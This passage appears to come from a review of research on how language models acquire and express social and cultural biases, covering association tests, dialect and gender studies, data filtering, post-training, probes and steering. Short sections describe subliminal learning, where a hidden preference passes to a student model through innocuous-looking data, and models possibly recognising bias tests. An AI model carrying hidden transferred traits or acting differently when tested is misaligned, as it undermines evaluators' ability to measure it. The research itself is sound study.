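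*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives an example with two sets of target words, $S$ (such as "math" and "algebra") and $T$ (such as "poetry" and "literature"), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ (such as "man" and "he") and $B$ (such as "woman" and "she"). The association of a word $c$ is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female ones:

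$$g(c)=\underset{a\in A}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(c,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos(c,b).$$

The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

$$d=\frac{\underset{s\in S}{\mathrm{mean}}\,g(s)-\underset{t\in T}{\mathrm{mean}}\,g(t)}{\underset{c\in S\cup T}{\mathrm{std}}\,g(c)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "math" has an association of 0.10, "algebra" 0.06, "poetry" −0.04 and "literature" −0.08. The mean is 0.08 for the two mathematics words and −0.06 for the two arts words, and the standard deviation of all four numbers is 0.084, so $d=0.14/0.084\approx1.67$. If every association were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.67. As with Kruspe's normalised music scores, the division removes the size of the gap. A large $d$ means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but the differences in similarity may still be tiny.

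Vectors trained on ordinary text reproduced associations like those in the human test. But *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the measure systematically overestimates bias, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that it can confirm a stereotype but can't show that one is absent. The measure is also hard to apply to a modern assistant, because companies often keep the internal vectors private and the vectors don't determine what the model will write after post-training.

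### Pairing words by prompt

Bai and colleagues therefore put the test into an ordinary prompt. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half from each of two categories, and has to write one of two names or group labels after each. For example, it might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after words such as "wedding" and "office". The score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1,$$

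where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the categories that stereotype links to each, and $N(s,X)$ is the number of words from $X$ that the model paired with $s$. The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if the pairings are balanced and −1 if every pairing reverses it.

In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" or "boy" after each of 14 school subjects. It paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, which gives a score of $5/7+5/7-1\approx0.43$. This reply alone proves little, because coin tosses would match the stereotype for at least ten of the 14 subjects about 9% of the time. In another reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on a list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Coin tosses would produce that result once in 65,536 attempts on average.

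Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. Race had the strongest effects, and larger models tended to have higher bias scores. The models never refused the word-pairing task. Contrary to the usual prejudice, they associated gay people with positive words.

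The results for race depend partly on which words the test uses. The bias was strongest with the word "black", smaller with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic names. English also uses "black" in negative phrases such as "black mood", "black market" and "black magic", so some of its link with "horrible" may have nothing to do with people. African and Arab names avoid this problem and still show some bias, so they are better evidence.

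### Knowing a stereotype without endorsing it

A prompt that asks a model to pair words such as "wedding" with the names Julia or Ben has no correct answer, and the stereotype is the only obvious pattern to follow. A sociologist who despises the stereotype could pair the words the same way just to complete the task. The pairings therefore show that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that it judges women less suited to office work.

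*Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example of the difference. When asked "could you be wrong?" after completing one of Bai and colleagues' prompts, ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings. It also indicated that it had interpreted the prompt as a request for stereotypical answers. It may have made up that explanation afterwards, since a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. By contrast, when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own replies, it mostly failed to notice the bias.

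Bai and colleagues don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model that had never learned a stereotype couldn't recognise one in somebody else's writing. They added a second test to see whether the associations affect choices. The model invents short profiles of two people and then assigns each to a task. In one prompt, a Black child and a white child enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Neither assignment is clearly wrong on its own, but the models disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less consistently than in the word pairings. They declined about a fifth of these prompts.

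When GPT-4 did both tests in a row, higher association scores went with more biased assignments. The regression coefficient was 0.986, and $e^{0.986}\approx2.68$, so moving from a balanced score of 0 to the maximum of 1 multiplied the odds of a biased assignment by about 2.7. A probability of 50% would rise to 73%.

This relationship is much stronger than psychologists usually find in people, partly because of the test design. Both tests were in a single prompt and covered the same subject. A model that has just written "Ben" after "management" still has that answer in its context when it chooses who should run the management workshop. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the second test mirrors the first and may not represent real use. They also found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time instead of comparing two. Di and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Sonnet 5's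 judgments of Chinese regions.

### Newer models, and models that recognise the test

Apsel and Jones repeated the word-pairing test on later models, with and without extended reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes on which bias had been most consistent and ran each 50 times per model and setting.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
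| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, the newer models were still clearly biased on these topics. Reasoning cut the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models by more than two thirds and hardly affected the other two. The Claude result better isolates the effect of reasoning because it comes from a single model with reasoning turned on or off, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in other ways. Llama has no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

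Apsel and Jones ran a second experiment to test whether reasoning weakens associations of every kind, using words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace". The models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant terms and words like "restore" with pleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce bias only where post-training has taught a model to avoid it.

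The model may recognise the test. The Implicit Association Test is famous, its word lists are public, and Bai and colleagues took most of their words from it. Recognition could lower a score if the model then avoids the stereotype, or raise it if the model completes a pattern it has seen in psychology articles. Reasoning had its largest effects on the notorious links between race and guilt and between gender and careers, and almost no effect on skin tone and weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have many ordinary uses that could hide the purpose of the question.

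One would also expect this pattern from a model that doesn't recognise the test but notices a stereotype and corrects it. Apsel and Jones didn't analyse the written reasoning, which might have shown which explanation was right. They accept that the models may be less biased or may only score lower on this task. Bai and colleagues ran some prompts with newly generated words, which guards against memorised lists, but a model could still recognise the format.

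### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test is harder to recognise, because the model gets the two versions of a request in separate conversations and neither version mentions a comparison. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th text, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two cues and $y$ is a score for the reply, the average difference over $n$ texts is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y(x_i,g_1)-y(x_i,g_2)\big].$$

Both versions use the same text, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the text's effect. A grim story, for example, gets grim replies with either cue. Random variation between runs doesn't cancel in any one pair, so the test needs many texts. The method is useful for value judgments because it doesn't require a correct score. Two people who did the same thing should get about the same amount of blame, even if nobody knows how much the act deserves.

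The comparison is fair only if the cue conveys group membership and nothing else that matters. This is hard to achieve because a name or a way of speaking may also suggest a person's age, income or education, and the model may be responding to those. Researchers use the same method to audit hiring.

### Dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used dialect as the cue in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. African American English has its own grammar, in which "be" can mark something that happens habitually. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy". The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, as well as a set of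 unmatched tweets.

They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompt never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4.

The adjectives came from surveys, beginning in 1933, in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five words that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with the dialect, and among the five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the models' answers were far more favourable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading adjectives were all positive in the open version (such as "brilliant") and all negative in the dialect version.

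The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in imaginary trials. With a tweet as the only evidence, they convicted the speaker of an unspecified crime 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a speaker who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English. The differences are moderate, but the tweets have no bearing on the crimes, so there is no good reason for any difference.

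Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. For speakers of the dialect, it was −1.15 with GPT-3 and −1.03 with GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. This is the clearest sign in these studies that post-training can improve a model's statements about a group without changing a related judgment, although the two models may have differed in more than the feedback.

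Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against informal or misspelled English did not adequately explain their results. They tested this explanation with Appalachian English, a dialect of a mostly white region, and with texts that contained random errors. Single features such as the habitual "be" also evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. These features can still signal social class as well as race, as they do to human listeners.

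The evidence is weaker for their most quoted claim, that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The surveys of people asked about African Americans, whereas the models read tweets and judged the speakers. A fairer comparison would ask people to judge the same tweets. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, listeners thought a Black speaker was more criminal and less educated when he gave an alibi in the dialect than when he gave it in standard English. People may well show the same gap between stated and unstated judgments as the models.

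### The nationality of an author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed the stated author of a text. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 subjects, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which gave $4\times4{,}800\times10=192{,}000$ ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

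When no author was named, the models mostly agreed with one another's statements, with average agreement usually above 90%. Naming the author as "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points across all subjects and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2 and by less than 5 points for the other two models, and Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

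The written explanations suggest that DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 scored statements on how typical they were of someone from the author's country rather than on whether they were right, so what looks like prejudice against Chinese people may be something else. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a defence of universal public health care 95%, but 0% when the author was from the United States, because the proposal didn't fit the American system.

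Germani and Spitale favour this explanation over hostility to Chinese people, and other results support it. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. On the environment, the attribution had no visible effect. DeepSeek Reasoner also gave 50% agreement to a statement for Taiwan's independence when no author was named, but 0% when told that it had written the statement itself.

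The behaviour is still harmful under this explanation, because the model stereotypes Chinese people as sharing their government's opinions and gives lower scores to those who don't. Dissidents would get the lowest scores. A further experiment could use statements that defend the Chinese government's positions. If expected opinion is the cause, agreement should rise when the author is Chinese, whereas a general bias against Chinese authors would still lower it.

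### The same offence by a man and by a woman

The most recent of these studies, *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers gender and finds a bias against men. It introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. One version begins "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Half of the design covers couples, and half covers disputes at work or in public.

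Ten models answered both versions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies on six measures, including punitive words, sympathy for the narrator and whether the reply put full blame on the narrator. In conflicts between couples, replies to men contained 3.3 more punitive words on average than replies to women and assigned full blame 23 percentage points more often. The table shows how often five of the models assigned full blame.

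| Model | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

The gap in blame ran in the same direction for all ten models in both settings, but it averaged only about 6 points in public disputes. In those disputes, the replies made the offence sound almost equally serious, with a difference of less than 0.05 on a five-point scale.

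Using Gemini 3 Pro as the scorer is risky because it was itself among the harsher models towards men. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 gave a difference in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 is also harsher towards men. Three human annotators compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender. Their majority verdict agreed with the scorer on the direction in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure, which is more reassuring.

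Si and colleagues tested extended reasoning on Qwen models and found that it didn't consistently narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them. This differs from its effect on Claude's word pairings. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a model can recognize that a question is about stereotypes, and a single confession about bees gives no sign of that.

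The gap in the couples' conflicts has another possible cause, because the swap changes the partner's gender as well as the narrator's. In the public disputes, it changes only the narrator's. A model might judge an act more severely because the victim is a woman, or because men are on average more dangerous to their partners. Danger could help explain why the gaps in punitive words and severity were largest for minor violence, but it explains the gap in blame poorly, since that gap was larger for invasions of privacy (26 points) than for violence (19 points). Adding same-sex couples to the benchmark would show whether the models respond to the gender of the wrongdoer or of the victim.

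## Training data, training stages and model internals

GPT-4o-mini may have ranked Chad last for how smart its people are because its training text contains little about the country, or because much of that text is unflattering. The developers may also have discarded much of what Chadians wrote about themselves. Adding text about Chad would fix a shortage but would make the problem worse if most of the new text was hostile.

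The causes also affect one another. In an invented example, the web has 1,000 sentences about a country's music. Residents wrote 500 of them, 400 of which are favourable, and foreign reporters wrote the other 500, 200 of which are favourable. A filter that selects for newspaper style, regardless of whether a sentence is favourable, keeps 30% of the residents' sentences and 60% of the reporters'. That leaves 450 sentences, 240 of them favourable. The filter has more than halved the amount of text and lowered the favourable share from 60% to 53%.

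### How much text there is about a group

Researchers can see the training text of OLMo-7B, unlike that of most models. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared the model's output about the food and clothing of 110 cultures with its training data. The model named more items that it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the data, and it named no such items for some rare cultures. It also named extremely common items regardless of the culture in the prompt.

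A shortage of text about a culture therefore seems to make a model's writing about it generic, as Bhagat and colleagues' stories also suggested. Generic writing doesn't necessarily express a negative judgment of the culture.

More text doesn't always help, either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) studied why models working in Arabic favour Western names, places and dishes. They collected 58,086 such items in Arabic and English, and 367 passages with a gap where an item belongs. In some passages only an Arab item makes sense, such as one about cooking an Arab lunch. For an Arab item $a$, the bias score is the share of comparisons in which the model finds a Western item $b_j$ more probable in the gap:

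$$\text{CBS}(a)=\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[P(b_j\mid c_k)>P(a\mid c_k)\big].$$

Here $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the passages, $M$ is the number of Western items, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model that always adapted to the Arab setting would score 0%. Models generally did better (scored lower) in English than in Arabic, with scores of about 15% to 30% for names and locations in English.

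Naous and Xu also had models find the item in a completed passage. Llama 3.3 70B found 95.6% of Western locations and 80.7% of Arab ones in Arabic, compared with 99.9% and 98.6% in English. In Arabic, there was almost no gap for food and a slight gap in favour of the Arab items for authors.

Accuracy on Arab items rose with frequency at first, peaked for items with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences, and fell for those with more than a million, so a lack of text does not fully explain the problem. Many of the most frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words, such as "makloube", a dish whose name also means "flipped". Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning, so models recognise them more easily. Items that are also common words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script, caused similar trouble.

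The way models split text into tokens makes this worse. A tokenizer usually gives a very frequent word a single token, so the dish and the adjective start with the same representation in the model. Accuracy was lowest for Arab places that took up a single token. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, so it can't be due to too much Western text.

These tests measure recognition and word choice rather than value judgments, and Naous and Xu had to use a public web archive in place of the models' real training data. Still, the tests show how a model can seem to prefer Western food because it fails to recognize a word as the name of an Arab dish.

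### What the text says

There is less evidence about the content of training text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, cite earlier research that found the political slant of a training corpus predicted how a model behaved on contested topics. For cultures, the best evidence is indirect. For example, Bhagat and colleagues found a link between a country's income and hardship in stories about it, but income is only a rough guide to what people write about a country.

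Text can also spread an opinion that it reports or even criticises. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. One prompt said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference can be explained by the larger amount alone, but the models treated it as a sign that Tenits were better.

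They then gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The papers describe it as a bias. The stronger the loss aversion a paper reported, the more of it the models showed in their own choices. If training works the same way, an article documenting prejudice against Chadians could strengthen the prejudice in a model. But the prompts told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect came from following instructions. The experiments also concerned money, and the text was in the prompt rather than the training data.

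### Who selects the text

Most of the web is poor training material, full of repeated boilerplate, spam and pornography. Developers therefore use quality filters, which are programs that decide what to keep. One common type learns from examples. Its developers choose a reference collection that they consider good, and a classifier learns to tell it from random web pages. If $x_i$ records how often the $i$-th word or short phrase occurs in a page, the classifier computes

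$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_ix_i)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. The score measures how closely the page resembles the reference collection. Whether that makes it good writing is the developers' own value judgment.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter for GPT-3's training data from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers and matched the schools with census data. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

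Each effect was modest, but they add up. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where house prices were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. By Gururangan and colleagues' coefficients, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000 would have an average score about 12.6 points higher than one in a wholly rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Location accounts for 6.9 of those points, education for 2.7 and house prices for 3.0. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

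The filter's scores were a poor measure of quality in any usual sense. It scored articles from unreliable news sites about as highly as those from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) applied ten filters to 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. One set of rules, which checks features such as length, repetition and symbols, removed 31% of the pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. Removal rates varied much more by topic, with the same rules removing 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. The regional gap may understate the total loss, because the pages had already passed a test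 for being in English, and such tests can miss English from countries where it isn't the main language.

Current training data filters often rely on a language model's ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the steps behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection. Its makers start with a web archive, remove adult sites, keep pages that look like English, and delete duplicates and badly formatted pages. A classifier trained on grades that Llama 3 70B gave to sample pages then scores each page for educational value. Requiring a score of at least 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, while requiring at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion. *IMU-1* (2026) uses the same classifier and raises the threshold from 2.75 to 3.2 during training.

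A filter of this kind could easily favour textbook prose over a village's account of its own festival, but this is a guess that someone would need to test by repeating Lucy and colleagues' comparison on such a filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a related problem with filters that discard text to which a small model assigns low probability. These filters keep text that resembles the small model's training data, and text in minority dialects often doesn't resemble it.

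Other filters target offensive material. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on English web sentences. One, a list of sexual words, flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It also flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people, 48.5% of those about people described as cisgender, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans.

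These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't mean that the word list would delete 99.3% of all text about Central America. The word list flagged nearly all of these sentences about Central Americans, while one of the other filters flagged 0.4% of them. A few websites full of sexual advertising could produce such a result. Two students who reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences would have kept 88.5% of them, but Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

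These studies show that filtering training text favours some people's writing. It may plausibly also lead a model to rate everyone else lower, but none of the studies tested this. Doing so would require training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing how they rate countries.

### Base models and post-trained models

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small open models from American, French and Chinese companies. They wrote short disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, as they should if a model has a real preference. Scores are log-odds, $\ln(P_{\text{China}}/P_{\text{other}})$, so 0 is neutral and positive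 numbers favour China.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Four of the seven models are Chinese. A score of +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1, since $e^{2.91}\approx18.4$. The three Western models moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction their maker's nationality would suggest, with Yi as the exception.

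Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. For Qwen, the contrast is striking. As a general rule, it is much less secure. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of seven would agree with the prediction, or at least six would contradict it, with probability

$$2\times\frac{7+1}{2^7}=0.125.$$

One of the six is Mistral, whose base version put almost no probability on either permitted answer, so its starting position is hard to measure. GLM counts as moving towards China, but it could equally count as moving towards neutrality, and the differences between its scores for all countries also shrank. Mistral is made in France, but its answers to English prompts were unfavourable to France, and only its answers to French prompts were favourable.

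Qwen's lean towards China also weakened when the model could write a sentence or two before answering. It then chose China and the other country almost equally often across 60 answers, although its probabilities still favoured China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one detectable with this kind of question. Their scenarios are about what governments do, so a lean towards China is weak evidence of how a model rates Chinese people or music.

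Post-training seems to suppress a bias mainly where a rater would notice it. After feedback training, the adjectives GPT-3.5 gave for African Americans became much more favorable, but those for speakers of African American English did not. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked small models for their impression of the user. Post-trained models strongly tended to answer "warm" and "competent" even when the user's message was rude or confused, while base models didn't necessarily do so.

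Preferences that offend nobody can grow during training, as mentions of Japan did. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly models favour the culturally expected one of two answers, where 0.5 means no preference. Base models scored between 0.51 and 0.55, and post-trained models scored between 0.60 and 0.74.

Post-training sometimes shifts a model's scores without changing how it ranks groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scores models for expertise on prompts that name a person's demographic group and occupation. Post-training generally raised the scores for every group but left the groups in much the same order. Clear reversals seem to be rarer. Baichuan's score for China changed sign, but its final value is too close to zero to count as a preference.

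The early steps of post-training may have the most effect on the values a model expresses. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally set these values. Later training on preferred answers rarely changed them much, which fits the early rise in the OLMo models' mentions of Japan.

### Leans that pass from one model to another

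Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. IMU-1's training data, for example, includes synthetic textbooks. If a synthetic textbook praises French bread and ignores bread from other countries, a model trained on it may learn the same preference. Developers can look for such passages and remove them.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preference from training data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student to name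 its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the student learns. Many researchers train with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a model's original table of weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The tables $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ is the width of $B$. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, whereas LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. In their experiments, a preference for an animal passed to the student most strongly at an intermediate rank, which differed between animals. The transfer vanished when they trained all the weights.

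The test prompt also had to match the training prompt. One Qwen student model chose wolves 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, which began "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%. Some preferences never passed to a student model, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

Subliminal learning therefore seems unlikely to be the main source of the leanings in widely used models, but it remains possible. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o, which they trained through an OpenAI service whose method is private. Most of the tests concern animals, and a few concern trees and bands. It is still unknown whether a teacher model's bias against a nationality could be passed on through lists of numbers.

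### Probes: reading a model's internal state

As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Many features of the text seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space, so that moving along one direction might correspond to text that is more French or more polite. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this idea, which covers some features, from a strong version, which covers nearly all. The methods that follow require only the weak version.

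A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a feature from the hidden state $h$:

$$P(\text{feature present})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Researchers collect texts with and without the feature, record the model's hidden states, and find the direction $w$ that best separates the two groups. They then test the probe on texts they didn't use to find $w$.

Deas and McKeown used probes to look for models' impressions of a message's author. They combined 131 words about warmth with 104 about competence, such as "caring" and "unintelligent", and had each model write 274,830 sample messages from users with those traits. They fed the messages back into the model, recorded its hidden states, and trained one probe for warmth and another for competence. The warmth probes were right 80% to 90% of the time and the competence probes 75% to 85%. When asked directly about the user, the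 models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing.

The probes' readings on real conversations also predicted how good the model's replies were and how much they hedged. The use of African American English in a message was one of the features that helped predict the readings. But the probes were trained on messages that the model was asked to write, so they may detect the style that the model associates with friendly people rather than any impression it forms of a particular user. Human readers' judgments mostly matched the traits that the messages were meant to convey, which suggests that the clues are in the wording.

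Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted to models' choices. They gave the probes the hidden state for one outcome at a time, presented alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The hidden states therefore contain information related to how much the model favours an outcome, even when there is no choice to make. This information could still be general knowledge of what people like.

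### Why finding a direction doesn't prove that the model uses it

Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that $h_2$ is 1 for Ghanaian music and 0 for Danish music. The model then computes its rating as

$$\text{rating}=5+2h_1+0\cdot h_2.$$

A probe can recover the country from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy, but the country has no effect on the rating. Real models also contain much information that a given answer doesn't depend on, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

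To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Steering does this by adding a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) sets out a careful version for valence, meaning how positive or negative something is. The method starts with the average hidden state for positive passages, $\bar h_+$, and subtracts the average for negative ones, $\bar h_-$. It then removes any part of the difference that lies along ten other directions, stored as the rows of a table $U$:

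$$v=(I-U^{\mathsf T}U)(\bar h_+-\bar h_-).$$

The amount added to the hidden state is

$$\tilde v=\frac{d\,\rho R}{\|v\|}\,v,$$

where $R$ is the typical length of the model's hidden states, $\rho$ is the largest fraction of that length at which the model still writes coherently, and $d$ is the dose. A dose of 1 pushes towards positive, −1 pushes equally hard towards negative, and 0 changes nothing. With invented numbers, if $v$ points along the first axis, $R$ is 10 and $\rho$ is 0.3, a dose of 1 adds 3 to the first number of the hidden state and leaves the rest alone.

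A strong push in almost any direction disturbs a model, so the experiment also needs to test other directions of equal length for comparison. Even a clean result shows only that the model responds to being pushed along the direction, not that it moves that way by itself when it processes the word "Ghana". To test this, researchers can remove or disable the internal component and check whether the usual behaviour weakens.

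*Cultural Binding Heads* examines attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In each model, two or three heads link cultural items to the identities they belong to. Disabling those links weakened the association by 9% to 23%, so most of it remained. The heads also exist in the base models, so post-training seems to strengthen this mechanism rather than create it. Linking a dish to a nationality is knowledge, and a model can do it without ranking one dish or nationality above another.

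A model can contain information that has little effect on its answers. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives an example from a different bias, in which models change an answer because of an irrelevant hint in the prompt. Probes found faint traces of the relevant direction in base models, but these models almost never followed the hints. After post-training, the direction was three to five times as effective at changing answers. A researcher who had only probed the base models might have predicted behaviour that the models didn't show.

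Nobody seems to have fully traced a judgment like Kruspe's music ratings to a model's internals. That would require finding a direction for approval in the model's activations, showing that "Denmark" shifts them further along it than "Ghana" does, and showing that the ratings converge when that difference is removed. Researchers have come closer to this in simulated hiring by editing model internals.

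### Attempts at removal

The evidence on post-training counts against a strict reading of Kruspe's doubt that anyone could remove judgments implicit in the training data. GLM's answers moved close to neutral, and a lean that appears or grows after the base model is finished can't come entirely from the raw text.

Instructions alone only partly reduce a model's preference for one country over another. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible whatever the countries, its preference for China on the "more justifiable" question fell from 3.09 to 1.37 in log-odds, which is still odds of nearly 4 to 1.

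Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a representative group of people who discuss a question and reach a collective view. To simulate one, the researchers drew profiles of citizens from US census data, had a language model play those citizens, and recorded the distribution of the assembly's choices on each question. They then trained Llama to give answers in the same proportions.

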